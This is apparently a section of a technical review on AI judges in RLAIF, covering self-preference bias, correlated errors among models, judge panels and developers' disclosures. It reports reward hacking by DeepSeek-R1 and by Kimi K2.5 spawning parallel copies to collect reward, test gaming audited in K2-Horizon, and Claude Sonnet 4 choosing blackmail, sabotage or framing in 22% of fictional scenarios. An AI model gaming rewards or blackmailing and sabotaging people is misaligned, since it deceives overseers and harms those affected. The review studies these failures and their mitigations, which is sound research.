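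In April 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models could recognise their own summaries of news articles and tended to prefer them. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that win rates alone cannot show whether this is favouritism, because a strong model's answers may be better. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracted a reference quality score from the score a judge gave its own response.

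Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this was still not enough, because a model that answers a question badly may also be unsure how to judge it, and may choose its own bad answer by guessing. They took cases where the judge's own response was the worse of the two, replaced it with another model's response that had also lost, and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement. Across the methods of four earlier studies, this uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

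Their results for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval show two opposite trends with size.

| Judge | Preference for its own worse response | Excess over another model's worse response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge was close to guessing, so it often chose its own response when it was worse, even without favouring it. The 32B judge made this mistake less than half as often, but about half of its remaining mistakes looked like favouritism. Some of that excess could still be a difference in quality because, although the replacement responses had also lost, a strong model's losing answer may be closer to winning than a weaker model's. Size is not the only factor, since Gemma 2 9B had an excess of 22.9 points, nearly twice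 that of the largest Qwen model.

Other recent tests have produced conflicting results on how common the bias is. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges after controlling for quality, though the judges varied a lot. Kimi K2.6 seemed to favour its own selections the most, but nearly every other judge also rated them among the best. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites work by Pombal and colleagues in which self-preference persisted even with objective rubrics. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes several studies in which judges also favoured models from their own family.

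Self-preference matters less for RLAIF labels than for leaderboards. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* notes that the labeller usually compares two answers from the same model, so neither benefits from the bias. The bias can return when the labeller wrote one of the answers, as in Sharma and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4.

Bias in a model judge can also affect the final test. *Preference Leakage* (2025) showed that judges favour "student" models trained on data from a related model. For example, if GPT-4 writes a policy's training examples and then grades the policy, some of the measured gain may arise because the policy has learned to write like GPT-4. The effect was stronger for smaller students and hard to detect on subjective questions. A study that uses related models for training and grading could therefore exaggerate the gains of small policies more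 than those of large ones, and make RLAIF appear to scale worse than it does.

### Errors that grow more alike

A judge without any of these biases can still approve a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures.

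Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it shared with them. It underestimated stronger models, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had got wrong. In RLAIF, such a judge would penalise some of the improvement in a policy that surpassed it.

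Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that does not rise simply because two models are both accurate. Chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) is

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option when each samples from its own answer probabilities. Expected agreement is this probability for two unrelated models of the same accuracy whose wrong answers are spread evenly over the remaining options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than expected from their accuracy, and 1 means they give identical answers.

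Suppose two models are each certain of their answers and right on 80% of four-option questions. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 65.3%. Now suppose both are right on 70% of the questions and both wrong on 10%. If they always choose the same wrong option on that 10%, they agree on 80% of questions and CAPA is 0.42. If they always choose different wrong options, they agree on 70% and CAPA is 0.13.

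Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. After controlling for the accuracy of the model being marked, the correlation between similarity and marks was 0.60 for the 7B Qwen judge and 0.42 for the 72B one. The correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.45 between the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 judges, but was the same for both Gemma judges. This bias seems to shrink as judges get larger, but not to disappear.

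Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar errors. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and differences in question difficulty explained little of it. Mislabelled questions might explain some of it, since two accurate models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, so it may not carry over to judging essays or advice.

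### A larger judge for a larger policy

As models grow, then, they make fewer errors but share more of those that remain. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, provide a formula that combines the two effects. If two models have probabilities p₁ and p₂ of accepting a false claim, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both accept it) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

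The table applies this to two invented pairs, treating one model as the policy and the other as its judge.

| | Smaller pair | Larger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 30% | 10% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Both wrong | 13.2% | 5.5% |
| Share of the policy's errors that the judge misses | 44% | 55% |

The larger pair approves fewer than half as many false claims, but its judge catches a smaller share of the policy's mistakes. Enlarging both models can therefore make the final answers more reliable but the judge less useful for improving them. This may be one reason Song and colleagues found no steady rise in the number of points a model could gain by checking itself.

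In real models, accuracy seems to matter more than diversity. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with 1.7B to 405B parameters on fixed true-or-false claims, mainly using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. A more accurate judge is therefore usually a better choice than a less accurate one from a different family. Gorbett and colleagues caution that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's own answers.

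Goel and colleagues fine-tuned 7B to 9B models on labels from 1B to 3B models, over 15 tasks. The larger models improved more on tasks where their errors differed more from the smaller models' errors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The study used ordinary fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning might give a different result.

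### Panels of judges

Averaging several judges' scores removes only the errors that the judges don't share. Suppose a plain, correct answer deserves a 6 and a confident, wrong one deserves a 4. Three judges all score the plain answer correctly, but all three overrate confidence by 3 points. Their individual errors on the confident answer are +1, 0 and −1, so they score it 8, 7 and 6. The individual errors cancel in the average, but the shared one remains, so the wrong answer wins by 7 to 6. Adding more judges with the same weakness would not change this. Mixing written principles, as Anthropic did for Constitutional AI, would not change it either if the model that applies them misjudges confidence under all of them.

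*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula for k judges whose errors have equal variance and correlation ρ:

variance of the average error = variance of one judge's error × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Averaging the scores of nine judges with independent errors reduces the error variance to 11% of a single judge's. If the judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.4, the variance falls only to 47%, and adding more judges can't bring it below 40%.

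Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, which is closer to RLAIF, the panel scored 92.7% and the best judge 95.5%. Having the judges write out their reasoning raised the correlation to 0.46, so this step may increase shared error even though it reduces position bias.

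Models still differ in which questions they answer correctly. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that always picking the right model out of 21 would cut errors by 54% compared with the best single model, but it is hard to know which one to pick. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

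Some pairs of models may be more independent than these averages suggest. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between a Claude and a Gemini model, but Kohli's most correlated pair, at 0.60, was also a Claude and a Gemini. The two studies measured different things, and the lower figure comes from 62 questions, which leaves a margin of about 0.25 either way. A developer would have to measure the correlation on the task they want the models to judge.

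Optimisation makes the remaining shared error more harmful. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed a policy that writes K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score across the judges. If the errors are roughly normal and the average error has variance v, the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average. For 16 responses and judges whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, this limit is 2.4 points with one judge, 0.8 with nine independent judges, and 1.6 with nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.4.

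Afrin and Shihab also proved that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If every judge scores a response 2 points higher than expected, the response may be 2 points better or the judges may all be wrong by 2 points, and they disagree with each other by the same amount in both cases. Using a stronger model as a reference does not solve this, because noise in its scores looks the same as an error shared by all the judges. Two references with unrelated errors can separate that noise from a shared error, and Afrin and Shihab suggest combining an exact checker with a held-out judge.

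Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without reference answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. The check misses errors when models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, and a judge trained to be consistent will make more of its errors this way.

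## What developers report about AI feedback in deployed models

Developers use AI feedback to train the models they release, despite these weaknesses. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot describe their methods in some detail, and both rely on AI judges mainly for requests whose answers a program can't check. Their technical reports are better evidence of how developers use AI feedback than of how well it works, because companies choose which failures to disclose and a new model usually differs from its predecessor in data, architecture and training.

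### Reward hacking at DeepSeek

The clearest disclosed failure comes from *DeepSeek-R1*, first published in January 2025. DeepSeek built its reward for helpfulness much as Anthropic had built its reward for harmlessness in Constitutional AI. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared pairs of answers, and DeepSeek trained a preference model on the results.

DeepSeek took several precautions against known biases. It had DeepSeek-V3 judge every pair four times, with the answers in random order each time, and averaged the verdicts. If each order was drawn independently, about one pair in eight had the same order all four times, so some position bias would have survived. DeepSeek kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1 point, and ensured that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths across the dataset. This left 66,000 pairs, all from questions that did not require reasoning.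 The preference model scored only the final answer, while a separate safety model also read the policy's reasoning.

As training went on, the helpfulness score rose, but the policy did worse on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. DeepSeek attributes this to reward hacking. It therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. For mathematics, coding and logic, it used rule-based rewards throughout, because it had found that learned reward models were prone to hacking in large training runs and took substantial resources to retrain.

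The labels came from a model, but this doesn't show that AI labels caused the problem, since Anthropic saw serious failures in 2022 with preference models trained on human choices. The Codeforces result is also indirect evidence, because the preference model was trained on general questions and a program rewarded the coding answers. Training on general requests may have hurt the policy's coding without making its general answers worse. Still, DeepSeek's preference model had the same architecture as its 671B-parameter policy, so using a preference model as large as the policy did not prevent the problem.

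DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 85.5 for DeepSeek-V3. Some of that gain may reflect how R1's training pairs were judged, because DeepSeek-V3 labelled them using Arena-Hard's prompt format. A different model, GPT-4 Turbo, graded the benchmark, but it followed similar instructions.

### Policies that judge their own answers

Moonshot stopped using a separate judge in July 2025 with Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Kimi K2 writes several answers to an open-ended request, then compares them in pairs using three sets of rubrics. The first covers general qualities such as clarity, and people wrote the second for particular kinds of request. The third bans specific tricks, such as opening with praise for the user's question or explaining why the answer is good.

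Kimi K2 learned to judge from preference data during supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, it continued to learn from its own answers to problems that a program could check. Moonshot thought practice on these problems would also improve the model's verdicts on requests with no correct answer. The WorldPM experiments give this some support, since much of what a preference model learned from votes about mathematics carried over to other subjects. But in those experiments, judgments of taste, the kind Moonshot wanted to improve, hardly improved with more training or larger models.

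Moonshot also warned that Kimi K2 might sound more certain than it should, because the rubrics penalised disclaimers and hedging and rewarded a single clear recommendation. A larger judge would not fix this, and if it followed the rubrics more faithfully, it would reward overconfidence more consistently.

*Kimi K2.5* (February 2026) extends AI judging from conversation to agents that write code, search the web or produce documents and other artefacts. The judges rate qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and appearance, and Moonshot adds their scores to rewards that a program has verified. Whether a high judge score can make up for failing the tests depends on the weights. It can't if passing is worth more than the judge's entire range of scores. Moonshot also uses several alternative rubrics to discourage reward hacking.

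Replacing an AI judge with a program doesn't prevent reward hacking if the program measures the wrong thing. Moonshot describes an example from Kimi K2.5, which can split a task among several copies of a model working in parallel. A simple formula rewarded it for starting copies, so it could collect the reward by starting many without dividing the work sensibly. Moonshot added a reward for completed subtasks and gradually reduced both rewards to zero.

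DeepSeek moved in the same direction as Moonshot. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company no longer uses preference models that output a single number. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy scores its own answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to write and judge at the same time. DeepSeek says this makes the scoring highly robust and requires few human annotations, but the description of the method includes no comparison with a separate judge.

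Training the judge and the policy together should keep the judge from going out of date as the policy changes. It also makes the training harder for outsiders to check, because higher scores could come from better answers or from a more lenient judge, as in Zhou's self-rewarding experiment with a 4B model. DeepSeek-V4 is far larger and also trains on checkable tasks, so it may behave differently.

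AI verdicts affect the final DeepSeek-V4 model only indirectly. DeepSeek first trains specialist models, each with reinforcement learning in its own field. The final model then learns from the specialists by distillation, which replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for earlier DeepSeek models. If a specialist has learned to exploit its own verdicts, the final model could learn the same behavior without training on a judge's scores.

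### Open recipes

*Rufus-Air*, a training recipe published in September 2026, uses a simpler arrangement. The reward is the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public preference model with 8B parameters, minus a penalty proportional to the answer's length. The prompts come from Anthropic's public preference data, but the policy's training doesn't use the human labels in that data. Every five steps, the researchers also measured the reward on prompts from Arena-Hard. This check can reveal that a policy has adapted too closely to its training prompts, but not that the preference model makes the same error on every kind of prompt.

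Before training, the researchers used the preference model to score existing pairs of answers from several datasets. It separated preferred from rejected answers by the widest average margin on HelpSteer3. During training, however, it struggled to consistently score the policy's own answers to HelpSteer3's instructions, which were broader and more complex than those in the other datasets. Again, a judge's results on a fixed set of answers did not predict how well it would do in training.

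Models can also influence each other through demonstrations. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models from November 2026. For the last round of fine-tuning, the developers had DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 write tasks and work through them. For part of this stage, they kept every attempt, right or wrong. Habits that one company's model learned from its judge could spread this way to models trained without one. The developers also audited the largest model's successful attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of agents working in a computer terminal, to check that it had solved the tasks rather than gamed the tests.

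### Anthropic's constitution and *Teaching Claude Why*

Anthropic now publishes *Claude's constitution*, a document about how its models should behave that is much longer than the list of principles in Constitutional AI. It applies to the company's main, generally available models but not to some specialised ones. A developer can give such a document to a model as instructions or use it to write and grade training data. Anthropic has described one such training use, a variant of Constitutional AI for training character traits. Claude wrote several responses to a message and ranked them by how well they fitted a list of traits, and a preference model learned from the rankings.

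*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent account of how Anthropic uses models to select and improve training data. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it did so in 22% of cases. They then fine-tuned it on different sets of AI-written examples and measured the rate again.

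| Training examples | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with bad behaviour filtered out by a model judge | 15% |
| The same, written under instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice, without the final rewrite | 19% |

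Filtering had only a small effect, even though every example that passed the judge showed the model behaving well. A judge can only choose among the responses it is given, and most of these ignored the chance to misbehave without explaining why misbehaving would be wrong. Rewriting helped far more. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and revised the response to match it. Without this step, nearly all the benefit disappeared. Training on 3 million tokens of the advice matched the result from 85 million tokens of similar scenarios.

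The step resembles the rewriting stage of Constitutional AI, not the later stage, which trains the model with an AI-generated reward. Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, though Kutasov and colleagues say the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. But they list how to keep those rewards consistent with the constitution as an unsolved problem.

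Filtering the examples with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training gave worse results than filtering them with the model judge. The researchers think the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of appropriate behaviour in these situations. They do not say whether people or models had labelled its training data, so this failure of a learned judge was not necessarily a failure of AI feedback. They attribute the original misbehaviour mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and left out situations where the model could use tools, and they do not blame a judge for it.

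Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the advice instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4, because Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour that the training was meant to remove. The experiments mostly used Anthropic's smaller and mid-sized models. Anthropic has since applied the methods to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how the effects change with scale.

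### Evidence on the size of the judge

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek compared judges of different sizes but did not train a policy with them. They built versions of their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, from models with 16B, 27B, 236B and 671B parameters and tested them on RewardBench. A vote over 32 judgments from the 27B judge was about as accurate as a single judgment from the 671B judge. When a second model discarded the less reliable judgments, the 27B judge did better than the 671B judge after sampling only eight. They conclude that using more computing power on each verdict can help more than using a larger judge.

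However, the smaller judge used much more computing power. The 671B model is a mixture of experts, which uses only 37B of its parameters for each token, while the 27B model uses all of its parameters. If the written judgments are equally long, 32 votes from the 27B judge take about 23 times as much computation as one verdict from the 671B judge (32 × 27 / 37). Eight samples take about six times as much, not counting the second model's computation. The smaller judge's main advantage is that it needs far less memory.

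The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3, a 671B model, to give feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions, and combined several verdicts by vote. Six votes raised the model's RewardBench accuracy from 87.0% to 89.6%. This is slightly above the 88.5% that the 27B judge reached with 32 votes, though the two tests may have used different prompts. Voting helped most on reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 84.3% to 89.2%, and made no difference on ordinary chat.

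Liu and colleagues' judges came from several generations of models by two companies, so they differed in more than parameter count. On a sample of 300 comparisons, DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the 236B judge, even though it is much larger and was trained to reason at length.

Final scores within a family of released models don't reliably show whether larger models gain more from AI feedback, even though developers often train several sizes in a similar way. DeepSeek-V4 comes in versions with 284B and 1.6 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek describes the same self-judging method for both. Before this training began, the larger model scored 55.2% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, while the smaller scored 30.1%. A higher final score for the larger version would therefore not show that it had learned more from its own verdicts. In the K2-Horizon family, the 3.7B, 7B and 375B models had a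 reinforcement learning stage, but the 32B and 36B models did not.

Successive generations are also hard to compare, because developers change several things at once. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2.5. Moonshot also changed the architecture, data and training recipe, and estimates that these changes made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for Kimi K2. To isolate the effect of the judge, a developer would have to train copies of the same policy with judges of different sizes, as Gao and colleagues did with much smaller models.
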